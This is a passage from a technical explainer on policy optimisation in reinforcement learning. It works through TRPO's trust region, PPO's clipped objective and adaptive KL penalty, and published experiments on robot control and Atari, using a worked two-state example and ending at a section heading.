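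The *line search* in step 5 corrects for errors in the approximation. Without it, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

In the two-state problem, $g$ is 1.8 and $F$ is $1/(0.7 \times 0.3) \approx 4.76$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the scaled step is 0.065, which gives $p = 0.765$. The actual divergence is 0.011, slightly above the limit, so the line search shortens the step. The largest permitted value of $p$ is about 0.762, where the true gain is 0.081, not far below the best possible gain of 0.101.

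A fixed limit works less well near the optimum. The surrogate is linear in $p$, so the best permitted update is always at the edge of the trust region, however shallow the slope. If every update goes to the edge, the second moves $p$ from 0.762 to 0.818, just past the optimum of 0.8125, and the third moves it back to 0.760, lowering the return from 1.281 to 1.259. The policy then keeps oscillating, and every second update makes it worse even though the advantages are exact. With Qi and colleagues' penalty, each step would cover half the remaining distance to the optimum, so the return would rise every time.

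Schulman and colleagues found that, on harder tasks, a fixed limit on the size of each update worked better than a fixed penalty. They compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, which updates the policy in the same direction but uses a fixed penalty coefficient, and they chose the coefficient that gave the best final performance. Both methods learned to balance a pole and to swim, but only TRPO learned to hop and walk forward, judging by the average of five runs.

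"Trust Region Policy Optimization" could compare limiting the average divergence with limiting the maximum only on the cart-pole task, where the policy had six parameters. Limiting the maximum led to somewhat slower learning but a similar result. This is weak evidence that the average is an adequate substitute for neural networks, because such a small policy has far less freedom than a network to change in one state while staying the same in others.

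### What the guarantee is worth at practical step sizes

In the two-state problem, Qi and colleagues' bound gives a step of 0.056, close to the 0.062 that TRPO's usual limit of 0.01 allows. In longer problems, the theoretical step is much smaller, but TRPO's limit stays the same. Schulman and colleagues used 0.01 in all their experiments, with $\gamma = 0.99$.

TRPO's theorem has a limit on update size similar to the one for long responses. The surrogate's gain is at most $2A_{\max}D_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the theorem can't guarantee improvement for any update with $D_{\max}$ above $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, which is about 0.005 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Even in the most favourable case, the guaranteed gain is largest at half that distance, about 0.0025, which is also the highest mixture weight that Kakade and Langford's formula gives.

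Sandhu and Parr compare 0.0025 with the step sizes of several deep learning methods. They cite a measured average KL divergence of about 0.05 for TRPO and PPO, and a target total variation distance of up to 0.46 for Muesli, a later algorithm. The table puts these on one scale using Pinsker's inequality, by which the average total variation distance is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence.

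| Step at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration, recommended step | at most 0.0025 in any state |
| TRPO's theorem, largest update it could certify | about 0.005 in any state |
| TRPO with a KL limit of 0.01 | up to 0.07 on average |
| TRPO and PPO with a measured KL divergence of 0.05 | up to 0.16 on average |
| Muesli | up to 0.46 |

Sandhu and Parr describe the divergence of 0.05 as at least 20 times too large for a guarantee. They appear to have divided 0.05 by 0.0025, which compares a KL divergence with a total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality ensures a distance of at most 0.0025 only if the KL divergence is at most 0.0000125, which is 4,000 times smaller than 0.05.

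Achiam and colleagues provide a guarantee that does apply to TRPO's practical limit, provided the program solves the constrained problem exactly. The old policy is itself in the trust region, so the best policy there has a surrogate gain of at least zero. Their bound then limits the loss from one update:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is about $-1{,}400\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the new policy's expected advantage is within 0.07 of zero in every state, including states outside the data. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, $\delta$ would have to be about 200 times smaller to rule out a loss of 100.

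Kakade and Langford report, without giving the construction, that a two-state problem exists in which their bound is exact for every $\alpha$. A guarantee that allowed larger steps would therefore have to use some property of the particular problem, such as how quickly a different action in one state changes the states that follow.

The theory explains why the surrogate's error falls with the square of the step, but it does not guarantee that a given TRPO update will help at practical step sizes. The case for a limit of 0.01 is empirical. Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO tended to improve steadily with little tuning, and Achiam and colleagues also report that it usually improves steadily.

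## How PPO's clipped objective works

Each TRPO step requires products with a large matrix, ten iterations of conjugate gradient and a line search. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted similar reliability from ordinary gradient ascent. They also objected that TRPO doesn't work with networks that contain noise, such as dropout (which switches off random units during training), or with networks that the policy shares with the critic. OpenAI's announcement of PPO described the difficulty with shared networks as a drawback on Atari and other tasks with image inputs.

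### Several gradient steps on one batch

The plain policy gradient method is much simpler than TRPO, but it takes one gradient step per batch and then discards the data. Collecting data is often slow, so it is tempting to take more steps on the same batch. The usual objective is

$$L^{\mathrm{PG}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the batch. The slope of this objective equals the slope of the return only at the old policy. After the first step, the policy being trained is no longer the one that collected the data.

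In the two-state problem with one shared probability $p$, this objective is $0.378 \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ per episode. At $p = 0.7$ its slope is 1.8, which matches the slope of the true return. At $p = 0.9$ its slope is 4.2, but the slope of the true return is −1.4. The objective has no maximum, so repeated steps keep pushing $p$ towards 1, and the slope grows as $p$ gets closer. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps like these often led to destructively large updates.

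The surrogate objective is better suited to reuse, because its slope in the example stays at 1.8 instead of growing. But its maximum is still at $p = 1$, so it also needs a limit.

### The objective and its gradient

Let $w_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the probability ratio of the action sampled at step $t$. PPO's clipped objective is

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(w_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}\left(w_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\right)\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

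The clip function leaves a ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ unchanged and replaces any other ratio with the nearer end of that interval. The constant $\epsilon$, called the *clip range*, is commonly set to 0.2, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The objective then takes the smaller of the two products.

Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that each sample's term has a simpler equivalent:

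$$\min\left(w\hat{A},\;\; \hat{A} + \epsilon|\hat{A}|\right)$$

The proof takes two steps. First, clipping $w$ and then multiplying by $\hat{A}$ is the same as clipping the product $w\hat{A}$ to the interval from $\hat{A} - \epsilon|\hat{A}|$ to $\hat{A} + \epsilon|\hat{A}|$. Second, taking the minimum of $w\hat{A}$ and its clipped version leaves only the upper limit, because any product below the lower limit is smaller than its clipped version.

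At the old policy every ratio is 1, so each sample contributes $\hat{A}$. Changing the policy can raise that contribution by at most $\epsilon|\hat{A}|$ but can lower it by much more.

Where the cap doesn't apply, the gradient of a sample's term is that of the surrogate objective:

$$\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta w = \hat{A}\, w\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Where the clip applies, the term is constant and its gradient is zero. With a clip range of 0.2, there are six cases, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) also groups by the sign of the advantage.

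| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $\hat{A}\,\nabla w$, makes the action more likely | $\hat{A}\,\nabla w$, makes the action more likely | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | $\hat{A}\,\nabla w$, makes the action less likely | $\hat{A}\,\nabla w$, makes the action less likely |

When a sample's gradient is zero, it no longer contributes to the update, but its ratio can still change because the other samples in the batch can move the shared parameters. In practice, many ratios leave the clipping interval. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore describes clipping as a limit on the incentive to change the policy, not on the ratio or the KL divergence.

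### What the minimum adds

Clipping alone would make a term constant on both sides of the interval. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms restores the slope on the side where the policy has got worse.

Action 2 in state 2 has an advantage of −5.6. If its ratio falls to 0.5, the unclipped product is −2.8 and the clipped one is $0.8 \times (-5.6) = -4.48$. The minimum is −4.48, as it is for any ratio below 0.8, so making the action even less likely doesn't increase the objective further.

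Now suppose its ratio rises to 1.5, so a bad action has become more likely. The unclipped product is −8.4 and the clipped one is $1.2 \times (-5.6) = -6.72$. The minimum is −8.4, and it keeps falling as the ratio rises, so the gradient still pushes the action's probability back down. With clipping alone, the term would stay at −6.72 and its gradient would be zero, so it would not correct the policy.

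In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) state that a sample's gradient vanishes only if both its ratio is outside the interval and its contribution is at least as good as it was under the old policy. They also found that clipping without the minimum performed extremely badly.

A sample doesn't push its own ratio in the harmful direction, except by overshooting, but with shared parameters the samples from other states can.

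### The two-state problem with a clip range of 0.2

The policy in the earlier example takes action 1 with the same probability $p$ in both states. Raising $p$ from 0.7 raises action 1's ratio, $p/0.7$, and lowers action 2's ratio, $(1-p)/0.3$. Action 2's ratio reaches 0.8 at $p = 0.76$, and action 1's ratio reaches 1.2 at $p = 0.84$.

The table gives each sampled action's contribution to the slope of the objective, counting state 1 once per episode and state 2 0.3 times.

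| Sampled action | Advantage | Contribution to the slope | Where the contribution stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 1 | −0.18 | −0.18 | never, as $p$ rises |
| State 1, action 2 | +0.42 | −0.42 | never, as $p$ rises |
| State 2, action 1 | +2.4 | +0.72 | $p = 0.84$ |
| State 2, action 2 | −5.6 | +1.68 | $p = 0.76$ |

The total slope is 1.8 at first. At $p = 0.76$ the samples of action 2 in state 2 reach their cap, which removes 1.68 from the slope and leaves 0.12. At $p = 0.84$ the samples of action 1 in state 2 reach their cap, which removes another 0.72 and leaves −0.6. The samples from state 1 never reach a cap, because raising $p$ makes the policy worse there. The minimum keeps such harmful changes in the sum.

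| Range of $p$ | Slope of the clipped objective | Slope with clipping but no minimum | Slope of the unclipped surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.76 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| above 0.84 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |

The clipped objective therefore has its maximum at $p = 0.84$, where the true return is 1.275. The unclipped surrogate leads to $p = 1$ and a return of 1.00, and the best possible shared policy has a return of 1.281. Without the minimum, the objective would have the same value for every $p$ from 0.84 to 1, so a policy that overshot to 0.95 would stay there. The minimum gives the objective a slope of −0.6 at that point, which moves the policy back toward 0.84.

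At $p = 0.84$, the ratio of action 2 is 0.53, far below the interval. This action has a positive advantage in state 1, and its samples there still push its probability up, but the samples from state 2 outweigh them. So a ratio can be outside the interval even at the exact maximum of the clipped objective.

The result also depends on the clip range. The maximum is where action 1's ratio reaches its upper limit, at $p = 0.7(1+\epsilon)$.

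| Clip range | $p$ at the maximum | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.267 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.275 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.205 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.057 |

At 0.4 the new policy is worse than the old one, which earned 1.18. The objective doesn't measure how quickly visits to state 2 decline, so finding a suitable clip range takes trial and error.

The clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate. The introduction to the PPO paper also calls it a lower bound on the policy's performance, but the derivation doesn't support this, because the surrogate can itself be too optimistic. At $p = 0.84$, the true gain is 0.095, while the clipped objective predicts 0.118 and the surrogate predicts 0.252.

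If every round maximises the clipped objective exactly, $p$ oscillates as it does with TRPO's fixed limit, but less. The second round moves $p$ from 0.84 to 0.808, where the return is 1.281. The third moves it to 0.846, and the return falls to 1.272. The slope near the optimum is small, so a limited number of small gradient steps may not move $p$ that far.

### Unseen states, noisy advantages and shared parameters

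The clipped objective deals with the three obstacles to exact policy iteration, though none of them completely.

PPO's clipped objective is an average over sampled states, so it doesn't require listing every state or finding the largest policy change across all of them, as TRPO's theorem does. But the clipping covers only those samples, not the changes that shared parameters cause in other states.

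Even when advantage estimates are noisy, the cap on the ratio doesn't depend on their size. The objective stops increasing at a ratio of 1.2 whether an action's estimated advantage is 500 or 0.5. Below that ratio, a larger estimate still produces a larger gradient. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) points out that clipping doesn't bound an individual step, so one large step can move the policy well past the interval before the gradient disappears.

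When the steps are small, the cap limits how far a misleading estimate can move the policy. With nine visits to state 2 from 30 episodes, the estimated value of state 2 falls below 1 in about 27 per cent of cases, and after a greedy update the policy never visits state 2 again. If the policy is instead a table, and small gradient steps on the clipped objective continue until the gradient is zero, the probability of action 1 in state 2 rises to 0.84 whether or not the estimate is misleading. In state 1, it rises to 0.84 if the estimate is misleading and falls to 0.56 if the estimate points the right way.

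| Update | Return if the estimate points the right way | Return if it is misleading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.19 |
| Clipped | 1.76 | 1.28 | 1.63 |

On average, one clipped update gains much less than one greedy update. But after a misleading batch, the clipped policy still enters state 2 in 16 per cent of episodes, and state 2 is now worth 2.72 instead of 1.6. The next 30 episodes would include about five visits, which would leave about an 18 per cent chance of another misleading estimate. Clipping keeps a wrong update small enough to reverse, but it limits correct updates too.

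Noise also changes the objective itself. In the unclipped surrogate, errors that average to zero cancel out given enough data. In the clipped objective they don't, because the cap depends on the sign of each estimate. Liu works out the slope of the expected term for an action whose estimated advantage varies from sample to sample:

- below the interval, the slope is the average of the positive part of the estimates (with negative ones counted as zero)
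- inside the interval, it is the average of all the estimates
- above the interval, it is the average of the negative part (with positive ones counted as zero)

For action 2 in state 1, subtracting an exact critic's value from the sampled return gives an advantage estimate of +2.82 in 70 per cent of cases and −5.18 in the other 30 per cent, averaging +0.42. As a function of the probability ratio, the expected clipped objective then has a slope of +1.97 below the clip range, +0.42 within it and −1.55 above it. With an exact advantage, the slopes would be +0.42, +0.42 and 0.

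In the example with one shared $p$, this moves the maximum from $p = 0.84$ to $p = 0.76$, even with unlimited data. Beyond $p = 0.76$, action 2's ratio is below the interval, so its samples in state 1 now contribute −1.97 to the slope instead of −0.42, which makes the total slope negative. Noise makes the update more cautious here, and the return is 1.259 instead of 1.275.

Liu also shows that adding a constant to all the advantages in a state can change the best policy under the clipped objective. Such a constant makes no difference under the unclipped surrogate. In the example, subtracting 3 from both advantages in state 2 leaves the initial slope at 1.8 but again moves the maximum from 0.84 to 0.76. An error in the critic's estimate of a state's value therefore does some harm under clipping, even when it shifts the advantage estimates for every action in that state equally.

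The ratio measures the change in action probabilities, so rescaling the network's parameters wouldn't change the value of $p$ at which clipping begins. Because states share parameters, an update that improves the policy in one state can worsen it in another. The objective sums over samples, so it weighs these gains and losses against each other.

### The full algorithm

Each round of PPO has four steps:

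1. Run the old policy for $T$ steps in each of $N$ parallel copies of the task. Store the states, actions and rewards, along with the old policy's probability of each action taken.
2. Estimate the advantages, usually with generalized advantage estimation. Where the data stop in the middle of an episode, the critic's value of the last state stands in for the remaining rewards.
3. Split the batch into minibatches and take one gradient step on each. Repeat this for $K$ epochs. The old probabilities and the estimated advantages stay fixed throughout.
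4. Make the new policy the old policy, discard the batch and start again.

At the first gradient step of a round, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and the gradient is the same as in the plain policy gradient method. Clipping matters only because PPO reuses each batch for more steps, and Schulman and colleagues reused the data heavily in some tasks.

| Setting | Simulated robots | Atari |
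|---|---|---|
| Steps of experience per batch | 2,048 | 1,024 (8 copies of 128 steps) |
| Minibatch size | 64 | 256 |
| Epochs | 10 | 3 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 320 | 12 |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.1, shrinking to 0 during training |

Both used a discount of 0.99 and $\lambda = 0.95$. A million steps of experience on a robot task makes about 490 batches, so the policy receives more than 150,000 gradient steps, compared with 490 if each batch were used for only one. The optimiser was Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. On Atari, its overall step size shrank to zero along with the clip range.

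The critic learns from the same batch, by minimising the squared difference between its value $V_\theta(s_t)$ and a target $V_t^{\mathrm{targ}}$ computed from the data. If it shares a network with the policy, the program has to combine the two aims in one objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[L_t^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1\left(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\mathrm{targ}}\right)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right]$$

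The last term is an *entropy bonus*. The entropy $S$ of a policy in a state is $-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. Rewarding entropy slows the policy's drift towards always choosing the same action, so the policy keeps exploring. On Atari the weights were $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.01$. An entropy weight of 0.01 would be too small to move the maximum from 0.84 in the two-state problem. For the main tests on simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues used separate networks and no entropy bonus.

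Many programs add further safeguards. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a documentation page for its teaching code Spinning Up, warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. Spinning Up takes up to 80 gradient steps per batch but stops early if the average KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold. Its default KL target is 0.01, the same as TRPO's usual limit. In the two-state problem, the clipped maximum has a divergence of 0.061, so a threshold of 0.01 would stop the update much sooner, near $p = 0.762$.

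### A penalty that adjusts itself

Schulman and colleagues also proposed a version of PPO that subtracts a KL penalty instead of clipping:

$$L^{\mathrm{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[w_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

This is closer to TRPO's theory, but it brings back the difficulty of choosing the coefficient $\beta$, since the best value varies between problems and even during one training run. The adaptive version therefore sets a target divergence $d_{\mathrm{targ}}$ and measures the actual average divergence $d$ after each round:

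- If $d < d_{\mathrm{targ}}/1.5$, halve $\beta$.
- If $d > 1.5\, d_{\mathrm{targ}}$, double $\beta$.
- Otherwise leave $\beta$ unchanged.

The new $\beta$ applies to the next round, so the rule doesn't undo an update that went too far. Schulman and colleagues report that such updates were rare and that $\beta$ adjusted quickly. They chose the factors 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that the algorithm was not very sensitive to them.

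In the two-state problem, suppose that $\beta$ starts at 1, the target is 0.01 and each round maximises the penalised objective exactly. The first round moves $p$ from 0.7 to 0.863. The divergence is 0.089, almost nine times the target, so $\beta$ doubles to 2. The second round moves $p$ back to 0.808, for a return of 1.281. Its divergence is 0.011, close enough to the target to leave $\beta$ at 2. In the third round the policy barely moves because almost nothing is left to gain, so the rule halves $\beta$. It will keep halving $\beta$ until the steps are large again, because it adjusts $\beta$ to bring the divergence near the target whether or not a change of that size is useful.

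The penalty also covers every action in a sampled state, while the ratio covers only the action the old policy took. Even so, clipping became the standard version. It needs no coefficient that changes during training, and it did better in the original experiments.

### Seven control tasks

Schulman and colleagues compared the objectives on seven simulated control tasks: balancing a single and a double pendulum, reaching for a target, swimming, hopping, walking on two legs, and running as a two-legged "half cheetah". They ran each setting three times on every task, for a million steps per run. They scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 episodes, rescaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on that task scored 1. They then averaged the scores of each setting's 21 runs.

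| Average score | Limit on the update |
|---|---|
| 0.82 | clip range of 0.2 |
| 0.76 | clip range of 0.1 |
| 0.74 | adaptive KL penalty with a target of 0.01 |
| 0.72 | fixed KL penalty with $\beta = 3$ |
| 0.71 | adaptive KL penalty with a target of 0.03 |
| 0.71 | fixed KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ |
| 0.70 | clip range of 0.3 |
| 0.69 | fixed KL penalty with $\beta = 10$ |
| 0.68 | adaptive KL penalty with a target of 0.003 |
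| 0.62 | fixed KL penalty with $\beta = 0.3$ |
| −0.39 | no limit |

The results strongly support using some limit. Every limited version scored at least 0.62, while the unlimited one did worse than a random policy. But that negative average comes mainly from a very low score on the half cheetah task. If the other six tasks had averaged zero, the half cheetah score would have had to be −2.7, so we can infer little from the average about how the unlimited version did elsewhere.

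The case for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker. The best clipped setting scores 0.08 higher than the best penalty setting, but raising the clip range from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the score by 0.12. The table has no error bars, each task had only three runs, and Schulman and colleagues picked the best settings using the same scores they report. The best fixed penalty, at 0.72, also scores close to the best adaptive one.

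Hsu and colleagues argue that the field dropped the KL penalty too early because of such tests. Their counterexample is a single decision with 100 actions. Half of them give no reward, nearly all the rest give about 0.5, and one gives 1. Clipped PPO settled on a mediocre action in about half of the runs. When a batch doesn't include the best action, the update raises the probability of the mediocre actions it does include, which makes the best action even less likely to appear in the next one. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, clipping still failed in 15 per cent of runs, while a KL penalty succeeded in all 20. That penalty put the new policy first in the divergence, unlike the penalty in the 2017 experiments. The example is artificial, but it shows that the ranking from the control tasks doesn't always hold.

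Schulman and colleagues then used the seven control tasks to compare clipped PPO with other algorithms, including TRPO, a plain policy gradient method with an adaptive step size, and A2C, a policy gradient method with a critic. PPO did best on almost all of the tasks. It had a slight advantage because its clip range of 0.2 was the one that had scored highest on the same tasks. PPO also trained a simulated humanoid to run, to steer towards a moving target, and to get up while cubes hit it, but these demonstrations didn't compare it with other algorithms.

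### Forty-nine Atari games

Schulman and colleagues compared PPO on 49 Atari games with A2C and with ACER, a more complicated method that stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. They ran each algorithm three times on each game, for 10 million steps per run. Which algorithm did best depends on whether one counts the reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learning, or only over the last 100 episodes.

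| Measure | Games won by A2C | Games won by ACER | Games won by PPO | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 1 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 1 | 28 | 19 | 1 |

PPO tended to learn faster, but ACER more often finished with the higher score. Individual games showed large differences in both directions. On Kangaroo, PPO ended with about 9,900 points, while ACER and A2C ended with 50 or fewer. On Demon Attack, ACER ended with about 38,800 points and PPO with about 11,400.

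Compared with A2C alone, PPO had the higher final score on 40 of the 49 Atari games. A2C is the more similar algorithm, so this comparison is better evidence for PPO's changes to the policy gradient method. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the clipped objective, because the Atari experiments didn't include a version of PPO without clipping.

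## Whether clipping keeps the policy close

A clipped sample's gradient is zero, so it can't pull its own ratio back when something else carries the ratio further out.

The simplest case is the single large step that Hsu and colleagues warn about. Suppose the policy for the two-state problem is a table, and one gradient step raises the probability of action 1 in state 2 from 0.7 to 0.99. The probability ratios are then 1.41 for action 1 and 0.03 for action 2. Both samples are past their caps, so no later step on this batch moves the policy back.

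Every probability from 0.84 to 1 maximises the clipped objective in state 2, so the greedy policy is one of the solutions. The first version of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues contains a general theorem that the clipped problem either has the same unique solution as the unclipped one or has infinitely many solutions. The theorem also states that exactly one of these lies inside the interval, but in state 2 none does, because action 2's ratio falls below 0.8 once $p$ passes 0.76.

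### How a clipped ratio keeps moving

Small steps don't remove the problem if the optimiser has *momentum*, so that each step includes a fraction of the previous one. For example, suppose the policy has one shared probability $p$ and the clip range is 0.2, so the samples of action 2 in state 2 reach their cap at $p = 0.76$. Each step is 0.01 times the slope of the clipped objective, plus 0.9 times the previous step.

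| Gradient step | $p$ | Ratio of action 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 1.00 | 1.180 |
| 3 | 0.801 | 0.66 | 1.280 |
| 4 | 0.846 | 0.51 | 1.272 |
| 6 | 0.906 | 0.31 | 1.212 |
| 9 | 0.933 | 0.22 | 1.164 |

After nine steps the policy is worse than the old one, although the slope of the objective has pointed back towards 0.84 since the fourth step. If the round ended there, PPO would collect its next batch with this policy. Without momentum, $p$ never rises above 0.88, even with steps ten times as large.

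Other samples can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues prove that a small gradient step pushes a clipped ratio further outside the clipping range whenever the gradient of the whole objective points in the direction the clipped sample's own gradient would have taken. This is likely when samples are similar. Across a million samples from simulated robots, the condition held in 25 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

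The clipped objective doesn't measure changes to the policy in states outside the batch. Suppose an update raises an action's probability from 0.7 to 0.84 in a state in the batch. In a state outside the batch where the logit is five times as sensitive to the parameters, the same update would raise an action's probability from 0.3 to 0.96, a ratio of 3.2. The clipped objective would be the same if that probability had stayed at 0.3.

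The new policy can also be far from the old one when the sampled ratio is inside the interval. Suppose a state has three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. If the update leaves the first at 0.5 but cuts the third to one in a million, the sampled ratio is 1, yet the KL divergence is 2.9. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more actions, or with normally distributed actions, the divergence has no upper limit even when the sampled action's ratio stays within the interval.

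*Simple Policy Optimization* objects that this is an extreme case, because it concerns a single sample. Over all the actions the old policy might take, the average distance between the ratio and 1 is exactly twice the total variation distance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\,\left|\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 1\right|\,\right] = 2\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)$$

In the three-action example, a large enough batch would also contain the second and third actions, with ratios near 2 and 0. If all the ratios stayed within 0.2 of 1, the total variation distance would be at most 0.1. Keeping the ratios inside the interval would therefore limit how much the policy changes on the sampled distribution of states, but clipping doesn't keep them there.

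### Ratios and divergences during training

Wang and colleagues trained PPO on six simulated robot tasks with a clip range of 0.2. They did ten runs per task, each lasting a million steps on most tasks and 20 million on Humanoid. On Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, more than 30 per cent of the ratios were outside the clipping interval at the end of an update. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task.

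A large share of ratios can fall outside the interval even when the policy has changed little. If actions follow a normal distribution and an update shifts the mean by a fifth of a standard deviation in every state, the KL divergence is only 0.02, but about 31 per cent of ratios fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The largest ratio is more informative. With that shift, the largest of 2,000 ratios would typically be about 2, so a ratio above 4 suggests that the policy moved much further in some states than in others, or moved further in every state.

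Ilyas and colleagues had measured both quantities on Humanoid, every 25 updates, for PPO, TRPO and *PPO-M*, a version of PPO that keeps clipping but omits many details of the standard implementation. All three produced ratios far above PPO's upper limit. TRPO's constraint allows this because it limits only the average divergence. TRPO's largest divergence in any state was several orders of magnitude above that limit, so replacing the maximum with the average, as its derivation does, leaves the worst state poorly controlled.

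In the same experiments, full PPO kept the average divergence low and PPO-M didn't. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the extra details, not clipping, kept the policy close, but largely the same team contradicted this when they repeated the measurement two years later. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that PPO-M also kept the average divergence below TRPO's limit of 0.07. They thank Chloe Hsu for finding a bug in their first implementation of PPO and TRPO.

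The implementation details still had an effect in the later measurement. PPO-M's divergence rose during training, while full PPO's peaked about halfway and then fell, even though both algorithms used the same clipped objective. Engstrom and colleagues had tuned each algorithm first, so their result applies to well-chosen settings and doesn't show that clipping limits the divergence at every learning rate.

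A small average divergence also doesn't make the surrogate accurate. Ilyas and colleagues compared the surrogate with the true return along the direction of each update on Humanoid. The two agreed early in training, but later PPO's updates often pointed towards lower true returns, even when the surrogate was computed from far more data than usual. With that much data, the direction of TRPO's updates matched the true return much better.

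### Is it the clipping or the details?

The standard PPO program contains many features that the original paper mentions only in passing or not at all. Engstrom and colleagues list nine:

- It clips the critic's predictions around their previous values, much as it clips the policy's ratios.
- It divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum.
- It starts the networks from orthogonal weight matrices, scaled differently in each layer.
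- It lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks.
- It clips rewards, rescales observations to mean 0 and variance 1, and clips those too.
- It uses the hyperbolic tangent between layers, and it limits the overall size of each gradient.

They tested all 16 combinations of the first four on Humanoid and Walker2d, with five runs each and a learning rate tuned separately for each. Clipping the critic didn't stand out, but reward scaling, the choice of starting weights and the falling learning rate each made a large difference, and the best results required all three.

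They then trained at least 80 agents for each of the following algorithms on three tasks. The table shows average rewards.

| Algorithm | Clipping | Extra details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | standard set | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | yes | none | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | no | chosen by search | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | no | none | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
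| TRPO with details | no | chosen by search | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The extra details raised PPO's score by 17 to 20 per cent on each task. Without them, PPO and TRPO were within 15 per cent of each other. With them, PPO was ahead on Walker2d, level on Hopper and well behind on Humanoid. This is strong evidence that most of PPO's advantage over earlier TRPO programs came from features that any policy gradient method could use.

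The result on clipping is less clear-cut than Engstrom and colleagues suggest when they describe the difference as small. PPO without clipping scored 13 per cent less than PPO on Walker2d, where the confidence intervals are well apart, and 6 per cent less on Hopper, where they overlap slightly. The two scored about the same on Humanoid, but the agents there had learned little compared with Wang and colleagues' PPO, which reached 6,621 after 20 million steps.

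However, an unclipped PPO that reaches 87 to 103 per cent of PPO's score is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, where the version without a limit scored −0.39. Wang and colleagues, who regard clipping as indispensable, also found that PPO failed on all their tasks both without clipping and with a clip range of 0.6.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the learning rate. Schulman and colleagues varied only the limit, so the version without a limit trained at a learning rate suited to clipping. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each algorithm, and the best starting rates without clipping were much lower.

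| Task | Learning rate with clipping | Learning rate without | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.0004 | 0.0000725 | 5.5 |
| Humanoid | 0.00015 | 0.00002 | 7.5 |
| Hopper | 0.0003 | 0.00006 | 5 |

Both versions made ten passes over each batch, so a lower learning rate limits how far the policy can move in a round. The two-state problem shows why a lower learning rate can replace clipping. Ten plain gradient steps on the unclipped surrogate, each 0.00625 times the slope, move $p$ from 0.7 to 0.8125, which is the best shared policy. With steps three times as large, $p$ reaches 1 and the return falls to 1.00. With the clipped objective, the larger steps end at $p = 0.786$, with a return of 1.275. Clipping therefore makes a badly chosen step size much less harmful, but it isn't needed if the step size is right.

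The tests also differ in what they searched and which tasks they included. The search for the unclipped version covered the extra details too, which gave it more room for tuning than standard PPO had. Engstrom and colleagues didn't include the half cheetah task, the main source of the −0.39, and no experiment described here retunes the learning rate for unclipped PPO on that task.

### What the proofs for clipping assume

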